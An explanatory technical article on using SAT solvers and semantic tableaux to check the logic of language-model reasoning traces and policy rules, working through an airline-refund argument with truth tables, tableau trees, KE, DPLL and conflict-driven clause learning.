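# Checking the logic of model-written reasoning with tableaux and SAT solvers

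## What is being checked, and the logic it needs

Logical checking of model-written text uses a solver to test reasoning and rules that a large language model has produced. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. It only accepts formulas, so each check depends on translating the text into them. A solver can determine whether one statement follows from others and whether a set of statements contradicts itself, but not whether an argument is wise or its facts are right.

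The text to be checked is often a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model writes step by step before or with its answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), distinguishes the query that the model receives, the trace and the answer. Evaluators split the trace into steps at sentence ends or blank lines, or have another model split it. They check the steps because a right answer can rest on a bad argument. The survey cites ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical traces, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

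Models also write specifications, formal statements of what a program, policy or answer must satisfy. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking models while they reason, has a language model turn a written policy into checking code, rule by rule. One example is a shop's rule that credit for a canceled order may go only to the original payment source. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a comparable service that extracts rules from sources such as staff handbooks and stores them as formulas (*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*). A typical rule makes employees eligible for parental leave if they are full-time and have worked for more than 12 months.

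A check translates the text into formulas, runs a solver on them, and reads the verdict. In AWS's worked example, a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and a chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. Language models translate the question into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the answer into a claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver tests the claim against the stored rule and returns `VALID`, so the application can show the answer. Only the solver step is mathematical, and AWS tells customers that when a correct policy gives a surprising result, the translation is the likely cause.

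### A refund claim as formulas

Suppose a model is handling a complaint to an airline, and its trace contains the argument below. The letters stand for basic statements: c for "the airline cancelled the flight", d for "the flight had a long delay", r for "a refund is due" and v for "the passenger accepted a voucher".

| Role | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The airline cancelled the flight, or the flight had a long delay. | c ∨ d |
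| Premise | If the airline cancelled the flight, a refund is due. | c → r |
| Premise | After a long delay, a refund is due unless the passenger accepted a voucher. | d → (r ∨ v) |
| Premise | The passenger did not accept a voucher. | ¬v |
| Step to check | So a refund is due. | r |

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or", allowing both sides to be true. The arrow means "if … then", and it makes a false formula only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

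Each of c, d, r and v is an atom, a statement that is simply true or false and that the logic does not break up further. A literal is an atom or its negation, such as v or ¬v. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) consists of clauses joined by "and". Since "if A then B" amounts to "not A, or B", the four premises go into CNF easily:

(c ∨ d) ∧ (¬c ∨ r) ∧ (¬d ∨ r ∨ v) ∧ (¬v)

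SAT solvers are programs that decide whether formulas of this kind are satisfiable. The form matters because most current solvers accept no other, as the textbook chapter *Decision Procedures for Propositional Logic* explains.

An assignment gives every atom a truth value. A formula, or a set of formulas, is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes all of it true. Premises entail a conclusion when no assignment makes the premises true and the conclusion false. With so few atoms it is possible to look at every assignment. Four atoms give sixteen, and the eight in which v is true already break the premise ¬v. The rest are these:

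| c | d | r | v | c ∨ d | c → r | d → (r ∨ v) | All premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F | T | T | T | yes |
| T | T | F | F | T | F | F | no |
| T | F | T | F | T | T | T | yes |
| T | F | F | F | T | F | T | no |
| F | T | T | F | T | T | T | yes |
| F | T | F | F | T | T | F | no |
| F | F | T | F | F | T | T | no |
| F | F | F | F | F | T | T | no |

Three assignments make all the premises true, and r is true in each of them. The step therefore follows, even though the premises leave open whether the airline cancelled the flight or ran it late.

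### Why solvers look for a contradiction

To check whether a step r follows from the premises, a solver usually tests whether the premises and ¬r, the negation of r, can all be true.

Let P be all the premises joined by "and", and let Q be the conclusion. P entails Q exactly when P ∧ ¬Q is unsatisfiable, so we can prove the entailment by refuting P ∧ ¬Q. This works because an assignment makes P ∧ ¬Q true exactly when it makes P true and Q false, and P entails Q exactly when no assignment does that. University of Texas at Austin's *Logical Consequence* derives the same result by algebra: ¬(P → Q) is equivalent to ¬(¬P ∨ Q), which is equivalent to P ∧ ¬Q, so P → Q holds under every assignment exactly when P ∧ ¬Q holds under none.

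In the table, adding ¬r to the premises strikes out the three surviving rows and leaves nothing.

The restatement means that a program that only checks whether some formulas can all be true together can also test arguments. University of Miami's *Logical Consequence by Satisfiability Preserving Transformations* points out that a method only guaranteed to find contradictions can check a proposed consequence but cannot list all the consequences there are. This limit matters little for traces, because the model has already proposed the step. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) negates the conclusion of each step and uses a solver to check whether the negation can be true together with the step's premises. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) runs the same test with Vampire, a theorem prover for first-order logic, the richer language that can express statements about "every passenger" or "some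 flight".

When the test fails, it usually produces a countermodel, an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Suppose the premise ¬v is missing because the model forgot to establish whether the passenger took a voucher. Then there is exactly one countermodel: d and v are true, and c and r are false. The flight ran late, the passenger accepted a voucher, and no refund is due. This shows the gap in the argument, which is that the remaining premises don't rule out a voucher.

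If we restore ¬v and add a fifth premise, ¬r, perhaps from a fare condition that rules out a refund for this ticket, the five premises cannot all be true, because the original four entail r. A countermodel must make every premise true, so the solver finds none when it checks whether the five entail r. It also finds none for ¬r, v, or any other statement. The premises therefore entail every statement, but only because they contradict each other. This is called vacuous entailment.

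### Four verdicts

A single test is not enough because of vacuous entailment. A careful checker tests whether the premises are satisfiable with the conclusion and whether they are satisfiable with its negation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, use a solver to run both tests on yes-or-no queries. The answer is true if only the set with the conclusion is satisfiable, false if only the set with the negation is, and "Unknown" if both are. They also test the facts on their own, since both sets are unsatisfiable exactly when the premises themselves are. This gives four verdicts, which have no common names in the field. The table sets AWS's labels beside the standard status names for theorem provers from Sutcliffe (2008), *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*.

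| Verdict | Premises with the conclusion | Premises with its negation | Sutcliffe | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Theorem | VALID |
| Contradicted | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | CounterTheorem | INVALID |
| Neither | satisfiable | satisfiable | NoConsequence | SATISFIABLE |
| Premises inconsistent | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | ContradictoryAxioms | IMPOSSIBLE |

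The original refund argument falls in the top row. If the model had concluded from the same premises that no refund is due, the verdict would be "contradicted". Without ¬v, the verdict is "neither", and with ¬r added, it is "premises inconsistent".

In Sutcliffe's naming scheme, ContradictoryAxioms is a special case of Theorem, because contradictory axioms entail any conjecture. For everyday use with a conjecture, Sutcliffe suggests that provers report only Theorem or CounterSatisfiable (some countermodel exists). A checker that relies on these two results will therefore approve any step whose premises contradict each other. To guard against this, Hu and colleagues make joint satisfiability of the premises a separate condition in the score they give each step.

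Researchers disagree more about the "neither" row. Lee and Hockenmaier record two definitions of a valid step in the literature. The stricter one requires that earlier steps entail it, and the looser one only that it not contradict them. Without ¬v, both "a refund is due" and "no refund is due" pass the looser test. *SymStep* (2026), which checks deductions in puzzles about who owns which pet, uses a fast test of the looser kind and acknowledges that a fabricated claim can pass if it is consistent with what the checker has already accepted. When a step is consistent but not entailed, *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) looks in the source text or in common sense for a further premise that would make the step follow, and reports the step as ungrounded if it finds none.

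### What a solver can promise

A procedure for testing entailment is sound if it never reports an entailment that does not hold. It is complete if it reports every entailment that does hold. It terminates if it always stops with an answer. A procedure can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a program that always answers "no" is sound and terminates, but it is useless because it never reports an entailment. A decision procedure needs all three properties. *Decision Procedures* (Farzan, 2020) defines it as an algorithm that "terminates with a correct yes/no answer".

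The refund example uses propositional logic, in which atoms have no inner structure. The truth table is a decision procedure for this logic, but a poor one, because n atoms require 2ⁿ rows. An argument with thirty atoms needs more than a billion. In practice, people use semantic tableaux and the algorithms inside SAT solvers, which reach the same answers by splitting into cases and dropping a case as soon as it fails.

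First-order logic has no decision procedure for validity. Sound and complete proof systems exist for it, but according to *Proof Systems for Propositional Logic*, one can only search for proofs and counterexamples, with no guarantee that either search will end. Checkers therefore need a way to report that they reached no verdict. Sutcliffe has a second list of statuses for this, including Timeout and GaveUp, and AWS returns `TOO_COMPLEX`. None of these belongs in the table of verdicts because, unlike a countermodel, which shows that a step does not follow, they show nothing about the step.

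"Sound" and "complete" also have a second meaning in this literature. In *interwhen*, soundness means that the generated code matches the written rule on all inputs, and completeness means that each rule has some code that covers it. These are claims about the translation from rules to code, and no theorem about solvers supports them.

### Which properties are logical

Checking whether a trace is consistent, like checking whether a step is valid, reduces to satisfiability. A trace is consistent if some assignment makes all its steps and premises true.

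Every valid step is redundant in one sense, because its premises already entail it, so testing for redundancy is more informative for rules and premises. A rule is redundant if the other rules entail it. Suppose someone adds to the airline's policy that a passenger whose flight was cancelled or long delayed, and who took no voucher, is due a refund: ((c ∨ d) ∧ ¬v) → r. The two existing rules already entail this, so deleting it would change nothing. We can find out whether an argument needs a premise by dropping the premise and running the check again. The refund argument needs all four of its premises.

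Two formulas are equivalent when each entails the other, so checking equivalence takes two refutations. The delay rule d → (r ∨ v) is equivalent to (d ∧ ¬v) → r, "after a long delay, a passenger who took no voucher is due a refund". It is not equivalent to d → (r ↔ ¬v), where ↔ means "exactly when" and accepting the voucher extinguishes the refund, because the two differ on a delayed passenger who has a voucher and is also due a refund. Many people would read "unless" in the stricter way. AWS uses the equivalence test for this kind of doubt. Several models translate the same text, and the share of translations that agree in meaning becomes a confidence score.

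No such test can establish that the premises are true. If the passenger did take a voucher, the inference to r is still valid, but the airline may owe nothing. Feng and colleagues note that their solver would accept "the sky is purple" as a premise if the argument needed it, so they have a language model judge the premises, which gives up the mathematical guarantee for that part. The test also can't account for relevant facts left out of the formalization. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may come out as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

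A validity check also doesn't test whether a step is relevant. A solver will accept the step from "a refund is due" to "a refund is due or the pilot plays chess", because it is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from coherence, which concerns whether a step's preconditions appear before it, and from utility, which concerns whether a step helps to reach the right answer. A trace that jumps from twenty premises to its conclusion in one line can be valid and still be no help to a reader. Validity also doesn't show whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer, since a model may settle on an answer in some other way and then write a valid argument for it.

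## Semantic tableaux: splitting a formula into cases

A semantic tableau is a tree that breaks a set of formulas into smaller parts and forks wherever a formula can be true in more than one way. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a branch, which represents one attempt to make all the formulas true together. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the formulas are unsatisfiable. A finished branch without a contradiction describes an assignment that makes them all true.

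The Dutch logician Evert Beth introduced the name "semantic tableau" in 1955. Fitting's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Tableau Methods* traces the idea to Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus of 1935, a proof system whose rules become a search procedure when applied backwards. Beth wanted a systematic way to look for counterexamples, whereas Gentzen's aim was to analyse proofs. Beth wrote the formulas in two columns, "Valid" and "Invalid", and had to subdivide both at every new case, which gets hard to follow. Jaakko Hintikka published much the same method, also in 1955. The tree that logicians draw today comes mainly from Raymond Smullyan's 1968 book *First-Order Logic*.

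### The rules

Expanding a formula means writing its parts at the end of a branch that contains it. Some rules only lengthen the branch, while the others split it because the formula can be true in more than one way.

| Formula | Does the branch fork? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | no | A and B |
| ¬(A ∨ B) | no | ¬A and ¬B |
| ¬(A → B) | no | A and ¬B |
| ¬¬A | no | A |
| A ∨ B | yes | A on one side, B on the other |
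| ¬(A ∧ B) | yes | ¬A on one side, ¬B on the other |
| A → B | yes | ¬A on one side, B on the other |

Every formula except a literal has a rule, which restates the meaning of a connective. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so the rule for ¬(A → B) adds both A and ¬B without a fork. A → B is true when A is false or B is true, so its rule forks into one branch with ¬A and another with B.

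A branch closes as soon as it contains both a formula and its negation, and it needs no further extension. An open branch is finished when its only unexpanded formulas are literals. A formula above a fork belongs to every branch that passes through it, so it needs expanding on each of those branches, but only once on each. Fitting points out that other logics can require expanding a formula more than once on the same branch.

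### The refund argument as a tree

To test whether the airline owes a refund, we start the tree with the four premises and the negated conclusion, ¬r. A cross marks a closed branch.

```
1  c ∨ d
2  c → r
3  d → (r ∨ v)
4  ¬v
5  ¬r
├── c                  from 1
│   ├── ¬c   ✗         from 2, against c
│   └── r    ✗         from 2, against 5
└── d                  from 1
    ├── ¬d   ✗         from 3, against d
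    └── r ∨ v          from 3
        ├── r   ✗      against 5
        └── v   ✗      against 4
```

The first fork separates a cancelled flight from a delayed one. In the cancelled case, c → r splits into "the airline didn't cancel", which contradicts c, and "a refund is due", which contradicts ¬r. The delayed case needs two forks, and its three branches also end in contradictions. All five branches close, so no assignment makes the premises true and r false, and the step follows.

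A closed tree also shows which formulas were used to close its branches. This one uses all five. Suppose instead that the fare condition made ¬r a premise and that the conclusion to test were "the pilot plays chess". The same five branches would close without using the negated conclusion. When a tree closes this way, the premises contradict each other and the entailment is vacuous. But a tree for contradictory premises may still use the negated conclusion to close some branch, so a checker has to test the premises on their own.

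Now take away ¬v. Four branches close as before, but the last one stays open, with d, r ∨ v, v and ¬r on it. It is not finished yet, because c → r is still unexpanded there. Expanding it creates one side with r, which closes against ¬r, and one with ¬c, which survives:

```
d, r ∨ v, v            the open branch, with ¬r above
├── r    ✗             from 2, against 5
└── ¬c   open          from 2, finished
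```

The literals on the surviving branch are d, v, ¬c and ¬r. They form the countermodel already given for this variant, the late flight with an accepted voucher. The last expansion was needed to settle c. Someone who stopped before it and took c to be true would have made the premise c → r false.

### Why a closed tree is a proof

Soundness means here that if every branch closes, the starting formulas really are unsatisfiable. The proof follows a single assignment through the growing tree.

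Suppose some assignment makes all the starting formulas true. The tree begins as a single branch, and every formula on it is true. Expanding A ∧ B on that branch adds A and B, which are both true. Expanding A ∨ B splits the branch, with A on one side and B on the other. At least one of them is true, so at least one side still contains only true formulas. The other rules work the same way, and expansions elsewhere in the tree don't affect this branch. The tree therefore always has a branch on which every formula is true under the assignment. That branch can't contain both a formula and its negation, so it never closes. Therefore, if every branch closes, no assignment makes all the starting formulas true.

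When the starting formulas are premises and a negated conclusion, a closed tree is therefore a refutation.

### Why the procedure stops

Some expansions leave the total number of connectives unchanged. For example, besides the connectives inside A and B, ¬(A ∨ B) contains two, and its parts ¬A and ¬B also contain two between them. We therefore need a measure slightly different from the number of connectives.

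Every atom and every ¬ has a weight of 1, and every ∧, ∨ and → has a weight of 2. The weight of a formula is the sum of the weights of its symbols, ignoring brackets. If A weighs a and B weighs b, then ¬(A ∨ B) weighs a + b + 3, and its parts, ¬A and ¬B, together weigh a + b + 2. A → B weighs a + b + 2, and its rule forks the branch, putting ¬A, which weighs a + 1, on one side and B, which weighs b, on the other. The remaining rules also add less weight to any one branch than the weight of the formula they expand.

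Each branch has a total, which is the sum of the weights of its literals and of the formulas not yet expanded. Every expansion lowers this total by at least 1 on each branch it produces, and the total can't fall below zero. In the refund tree, the total starts at 19. Along the rightmost branch, it drops to 16 after the first fork, then to 13, then to 10, where the branch closes.

If the starting total is M, no branch can go through more than M expansions. Each fork has only two sides, so the tree has at most 2^M branches and its construction must end. This bound is very loose (more than half a million for the refund argument, which needed five branches), but any finite bound proves termination. The proof fails for formulas with quantifiers, because a statement about every passenger may need expanding again for each new passenger that appears on the branch.

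### Why a finished open branch is a countermodel

Completeness is the converse claim that if the starting formulas are unsatisfiable, the tree must close. To prove this, it is enough to show that every finished open branch yields an assignment that makes the starting formulas true.

Since such a branch is open, it never contains both an atom and its negation. Whenever it contains a formula that has a rule, it also contains the parts that the rule adds or, if the rule forks, the part from one of the sides. A set of formulas with these two properties is a Hintikka set. The second property goes only from a formula to its parts, so a Hintikka set that contains A ∧ B must contain A and B, but one that contains A and B need not contain A ∧ B. Fitting credits Hintikka with the insight that this half of the usual truth conditions determines the rest.

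Some assignment makes every literal on the branch true, because no two of them conflict. Any atom that the literals leave out can take either value. We can show that this assignment also makes the longer formulas true by taking them in order of weight. Suppose A ∨ B is on the branch and every lighter formula on the branch is true. At least one of A and B is on the branch and weighs less, so it is true, and that makes A ∨ B true. For A ∧ B, both parts are on the branch and both are true, so A ∧ B is true. For the other rules too, true parts make the whole formula true. The assignment therefore makes every formula on the branch true, including those at the top of the tree.

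The surviving branch in the voucher case can serve as a test. It contains d, so c ∨ d is true. It contains ¬c, so c → r is true. It contains v, so r ∨ v is true, and therefore d → (r ∨ v) is true.

### Order changes the size of the tree

The rules can be applied to a branch in any order. The proofs above don't depend on the order, so whichever order is used, the tableau closes if and only if the set is unsatisfiable. In Fitting's words, the choices affect "efficiency, not success".

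The effect on efficiency is already visible in the refund argument. If we start again from the fork into c and d, but expand the delay rule first on the cancelled side and the cancellation rule first on the delayed side, each side needs four branches, so the tree has eight branches instead of five. The extra branches come from working out, for instance, what follows from a long delay in the case where the airline cancelled.

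Expanding non-forking formulas early helps keep a tree small, because any formula left unexpanded above a fork has to be expanded on both sides. It also helps to choose forks where one side closes at once, as in the five-branch tree after its first split. Neither technique guarantees the smallest tree.

### When a truth table is shorter

Tableaux have a reputation for taking less work than truth tables, and the refund argument needs only five branches in a tableau, compared with sixteen rows in a table. Richard Jeffrey's textbook *Formal Logic* attributed the advantage to "searching whole blocks of cases at once". If the argument had only its first premise, for example, a branch with c and ¬r would be finished and open without settling d or v, so it would cover four rows of the table. Beth thought tableau proofs might be, in a sense, "the shortest ones which are possible".

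D'Agostino (1990), in *Investigations into the Complexity of Some Propositional Calculi*, objected that the number of rows in a truth table depends on how many atoms there are, while the size of a tableau depends mainly on how long the formulas are. A truth table can therefore be smaller than a tableau for a "fat" set of formulas, meaning one that is long but has few atoms.

D'Agostino's extreme example takes n atoms and forms every clause that contains each atom exactly once, either plain or negated. There are 2ⁿ such clauses. With two atoms, p and q, they are:

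(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)

Every assignment makes exactly one of the clauses false, so the set is unsatisfiable, and a truth table shows this in 2ⁿ rows. Suppose a tableau splits each clause into all its literals at once, with one new branch per literal. The first clause creates n branches. If a branch already has literals for k of the atoms, whichever clause comes next has n − k literals for the remaining atoms. None of these can contradict the branch, so each creates an open branch with one more atom settled. Some extension of a branch therefore stays open until all n atoms are settled, and the tree must contain at least n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n! branches.

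With ten atoms, the tableau has 3,628,800 branches, while the truth table has 1,024 rows. A row takes more work than a branch because it means checking up to 1,024 clauses, but even the full table has only 1,048,576 entries. *The Relative Complexity of Analytic Tableaux and SL-Resolution* (Vellino, 1993) gives the same order of growth, n!, for the smallest tableaux. It counts 48 nodes for three atoms, which is still fewer than the 64 entries in the corresponding table.

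In the 1990 monograph, D'Agostino claimed but did not prove that such examples defeat tableaux in general. *Are tableaux an improvement on truth-tables?* (D'Agostino 1992) proved that Smullyan's tableaux cannot "p-simulate" truth tables, meaning that there is no polynomial p such that every truth-table proof of size s has a tableau proof of the same formula of size at most p(s). *The Taming of the Cut* (D'Agostino and Mondadori 1994) called this a "computational scandal".

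Vellino also describes sets of clauses for which the tableau is exponentially smaller than the truth table, so neither method is always more efficient. One of these sets has 14 atoms, which gives a truth table of 16,384 rows, but a tableau with 38 nodes refutes it. An argument like the refund one, with four atoms and four short premises, isn't fat in D'Agostino's sense.

The count of n! applies to tableaux that split a whole clause at once. The two-way rule for ∨ lets us split off one literal and leave the rest of the clause for later, which can make the tree much smaller. *The proof complexity of analytic and clausal tableaux* (2000) proves that the clause-at-once version cannot polynomially simulate the two-way version. It also corrects a lower bound that logicians had long quoted for a different family of formulas, proposed by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow. The published arguments for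 that bound did not distinguish the two versions, and the formulas have two-way tableau proofs exponentially shorter than the bound allowed.

### Splitting on true or false

The waste comes from the fork for A ∨ B. One branch assumes A and the other assumes B, but the B branch doesn't rule out A. Assignments that make both true therefore belong to both branches, and the search may cover them twice.

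D'Agostino shows this with four clauses: A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬B, ¬A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ ¬C. The first clause splits the tree into an A branch and a B branch. Under A, splitting the last two clauses gives three branches that all close, so A can't be true. Under B, the second clause splits into A and ¬B. The ¬B branch closes immediately, but the A branch repeats the same three-branch refutation because a result from one side of the tree can't be reused on the other. The finished tree has seven closed branches. In a larger problem, the repeated part may itself contain repetitions, which makes the tree larger still.

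The repair is to make the two sides exclude each other. In the system KE, which Marco Mondadori proposed in 1988 and D'Agostino developed, the only rule that forks a branch chooses a formula A and puts A on one side and ¬A on the other. The non-forking tableau rules stay as they were. In place of the old forks there are rules that use two formulas from the same branch:

- From A ∨ B and ¬A, add B. From A ∨ B and ¬B, add A.
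- From A → B and A, add B. From A → B and ¬B, add ¬A.
- From ¬(A ∧ B) and A, add ¬B. From ¬(A ∧ B) and B, add ¬A.

For the four clauses, KE splits once, on whether A is true, so it needs two branches instead of seven. If A is true, the last two clauses give C and ¬C. If A is false, the first two give B and ¬B.

The refund argument needs no split. From ¬r and c → r we get ¬c, which together with c ∨ d gives d. The delay rule then gives r ∨ v, and with ¬r this gives v, which contradicts ¬v. In other words, if no refund were due, the airline can't have cancelled, so the flight was late, so the passenger must have taken a voucher, but the passenger didn't. This is a complete refutation on a single branch, and it is close to how a person would argue the point.

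KE is sound because any assignment makes either A or ¬A true. A can be any formula, but D'Agostino proved that KE stays complete if A is always a part of some forking formula that the branch has not yet dealt with, which leaves finitely many candidates. KE can also reproduce any tableau refutation with at most twice as many nodes. For the set of all 2ⁿ clauses, it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ branches, or 512 when n is 10. More generally, for a formula of length m with k atoms, KE has a refutation whose size is at most proportional to m × 2ᵏ, which is about the size of the formula's truth table.

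That is still exponential in the number of atoms, and a poor choice of splits can make a KE tree grow enormously on problems that have small refutations. D'Agostino suggests splitting on a formula that occurs many times on the branch. The monograph also shows that when every formula is a clause, KE with two added simplification rules is equivalent to the procedure that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960 and that Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland refined in 1962.

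## How SAT solvers split cases, and how their answers are checked

SAT solvers split cases much as KE does. A solver picks an atom, tries one truth value, and turns to the other if the first fails. Modern solvers also work out why a case failed and store the reason as a new clause, which keeps them from repeating the failure elsewhere. In *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) reported that solvers could handle industrial problems with tens of thousands of atoms and millions of clauses. Nobody can retrace a search of that size by hand, so solvers also produce certificates for simpler programs to check.

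### Turning a formula into clauses

The premises of the refund argument were almost clauses from the start. Other formulas need more work. The direct method uses the distributive law, which turns (a ∧ b) ∨ e into (a ∨ e) ∧ (b ∨ e). Suppose an airline's policy lists n situations that entitle a passenger to a refund, each with two conditions, and a premise states that at least one situation applies:

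(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ)

The direct conversion produces one clause for each way of choosing one condition from every situation, so n situations with two conditions each produce 2ⁿ clauses. Twenty situations produce 1,048,576 clauses of twenty literals each.

Tseytin's conversion (also spelled Tseitin) avoids this by giving names to parts of the formula. Each situation gets a new atom xᵢ and three clauses that make xᵢ equivalent to aᵢ ∧ bᵢ:

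(¬xᵢ ∨ aᵢ) ∧ (¬xᵢ ∨ bᵢ) ∧ (xᵢ ∨ ¬aᵢ ∨ ¬bᵢ)

The first two clauses make both conditions true whenever xᵢ is true, and the third makes xᵢ true whenever both conditions are. The premise shrinks to x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₙ, and twenty situations now need 61 clauses. For an arbitrary formula, the conversion names every compound part, working from the inside out, and includes the name of the whole formula as a final clause. Each ∧, ∨ or → adds at most three clauses, so the result grows only in proportion to the length of the original.

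The new CNF contains extra atoms, so it is not equivalent to the original formula, but it is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Every assignment that makes the original true extends in exactly one way to an assignment that makes the clauses true, and dropping the extra atoms from an assignment that makes the clauses true gives one that makes the original true. Showing that the CNF is unsatisfiable is therefore enough to refute the original. If the solver instead finds a countermodel, ignoring the extra atoms gives a countermodel in the original terms.

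### DPLL

The procedure of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland goes by their initials, DPLL. It keeps a list of the literals that it currently takes to be true and changes the list in three ways:

- **Unit propagation.** If every literal but one in a clause is false, and the last one has no value yet, the solver adds that literal to the list.
- **Decision.** If no clause forces a literal, the solver picks an atom without a value and guesses one.
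- **Backtracking.** If every literal in some clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict. It removes the latest decision and everything after it, then adds the opposite literal, which no longer counts as a guess. If there is no decision left to remove, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The classical procedure also makes a literal true if its negation occurs nowhere in the formula. Modern solvers normally apply that rule only before the search begins.

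Propagation alone settles the refund argument. The solver starts from the clauses for the four premises and the negated conclusion, ¬r:

| Literal added | Clause that forces it |
|---|---|
| ¬v | ¬v |
| ¬r | ¬r |
| ¬c | ¬c ∨ r |
| d | c ∨ d |
| conflict | ¬d ∨ r ∨ v |

The solver has reached a conflict without making a decision, so the five clauses are unsatisfiable and the refund is due. KE's single-branch refutation used the same reasoning. Without the premise ¬v, propagation alone leads to the countermodel in which the flight is late and the voucher is accepted.

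D'Agostino's four clauses do require a decision, because each has two literals and so none forces a value at the start. If the solver first sets A to true, propagation ends in a conflict. The solver then backtracks, sets A to false and reaches another conflict. These two cases match the two branches of the KE tree.

A solver propagates after every decision, so scanning millions of clauses each time would be too slow. A common technique is to watch two non-false literals in each clause. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force an assignment, and the solver doesn't need to check it.

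### Learning from a conflict

Backtracking discards the reason for a failure. Take the clauses ¬x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ z and ¬y ∨ ¬z as part of a larger formula, in which an atom p occurs only in other clauses. The solver happens to decide p first:

```
p      decision
x      decision
y      from ¬x ∨ y
z      from ¬x ∨ z
       conflict: every literal in ¬y ∨ ¬z is false
```

DPLL goes back to p and adds ¬x beneath it. If the other clauses later rule out p, DPLL switches to ¬p and removes everything below p, including ¬x. It may then decide x again and run into the same conflict, although p had nothing to do with it. If DPLL decides k irrelevant atoms before x, the conflict can recur up to 2ᵏ times.

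Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) prevents this. For each propagated literal, the solver records the clause that forced it. These records form an implication graph, with arrows from the forcing literals to the literal they forced. Here arrows run from x to y and z, and from y and z to the conflict, but none starts at p.

The solver then works backwards from the conflict by resolution, the rule that derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". It starts with the false clause, ¬y ∨ ¬z, and resolves it with ¬x ∨ z, the clause that forced z, to get ¬x ∨ ¬y. Resolving this with ¬x ∨ y, the clause that forced y, gives ¬x. The solver adds this learned clause to the formula and backjumps to the earliest point where the clause would have forced a literal. Since ¬x has only one literal, that point is before any decision. The solver undoes its assignments to both p and x, and ¬x holds whatever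 value p gets later.

Other backjumps keep some of the decisions. An example from Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, with letters in place of their numbers, has the clauses ¬a ∨ b, ¬e ∨ f, ¬g ∨ ¬h and h ∨ ¬g ∨ ¬b. The solver decides a, e and g in turn, which forces b, f and ¬h and makes the last clause false. Resolving that clause with ¬g ∨ ¬h gives ¬g ∨ ¬b. This new clause would have forced ¬g as soon as b was true, so the solver keeps a and b, removes e and f, and adds ¬g. Plain backtracking would have kept e and f, though the conflict didn't depend on them.

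The solver must also choose how far back to trace. A decision and the literals propagated after it form a decision level, and most solvers stop when the clause contains only one literal from the latest level. That literal's negation is the first unique implication point. Suppose that, in the example with p, the solver had decided w and the clause ¬w ∨ x had forced x. Tracing all the way back would give the clause ¬w. The solver instead stops at the clause ¬x, which is more useful because it also excludes cases where something other than w makes x true.

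Learned clauses accumulate and slow propagation, so solvers delete those that have not been involved in recent conflicts or propagations. Solvers also restart from time to time, clearing the list of literals but keeping the learned clauses. The new clauses influence the next decisions, so the solver may approach the problem in a different order. Because every learned clause comes from resolution steps, known limits on resolution proofs also apply to CDCL.

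### Why the search is correct and ends

Solvers differ in which atoms they decide, which clauses they learn and when they restart. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cover all these variants with one set of proofs by leaving the choices open. In their abstract DPLL, a state consists of the list of literals M and the current clauses F, and a solver may take any step that one of these rules allows:

| Rule | Step | Condition |
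|---|---|---|
| UnitPropagate | add l to M | F contains a clause C ∨ l, M makes C false, and l has no value |
| Decide | add l to M as a decision | l or ¬l occurs in F, and l has no value |
| Backjump | remove a decision and everything after it, then add l | M makes a clause false, and F entails some C ∨ l whose part C is false under what remains of M |
| Fail | report "unsatisfiable" | M makes a clause false and contains no decision |
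| Learn | add a clause to F | F entails the clause, which contains no new atoms |
| Forget | remove a clause from F | the remaining clauses entail it |
| Restart | empty M | none |

The framework is general enough for a transformer to simulate in its chain of thought, and *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that does this.

In every state, the current clauses are equivalent to the original formula, because Learn and Forget only add or remove clauses that the others entail. The clauses that CDCL learns meet this condition because it derives them by resolution, which produces only what its inputs entail. Together, the original formula and the decisions made so far always entail every literal in M, so only the decisions are guesses.

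When the solver reports "unsatisfiable", M contains no decisions, so the formula alone entails every literal in M. Those literals make some clause false, but the formula also entails that clause, so no assignment can make the formula true.

Suppose instead that the solver stops because none of the search rules applies. Then every atom in the formula has a value, or else Decide would apply, and no clause is false, or else Fail or Backjump would apply. M therefore makes every clause true. This argument requires Backjump to be available whenever there is a false clause and at least one decision. It always is, because the solver can backjump using the clause made of the negations of all current decisions, which gives ordinary backtracking.

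The termination proof needs a measure of progress. Counting the literals in M won't work, because a backjump can remove many of them. Instead, we can write down how many propagated literals each level contains, starting with those that depend on no decision. In the example with p, the lists are:

| M | Propagated literals per level |
|---|---|
| empty | 0 |
| p | 0, 0 |
| p, x | 0, 0, 0 |
| p, x, y | 0, 0, 1 |
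| p, x, y, z | 0, 0, 2 |
| ¬x | 1 |

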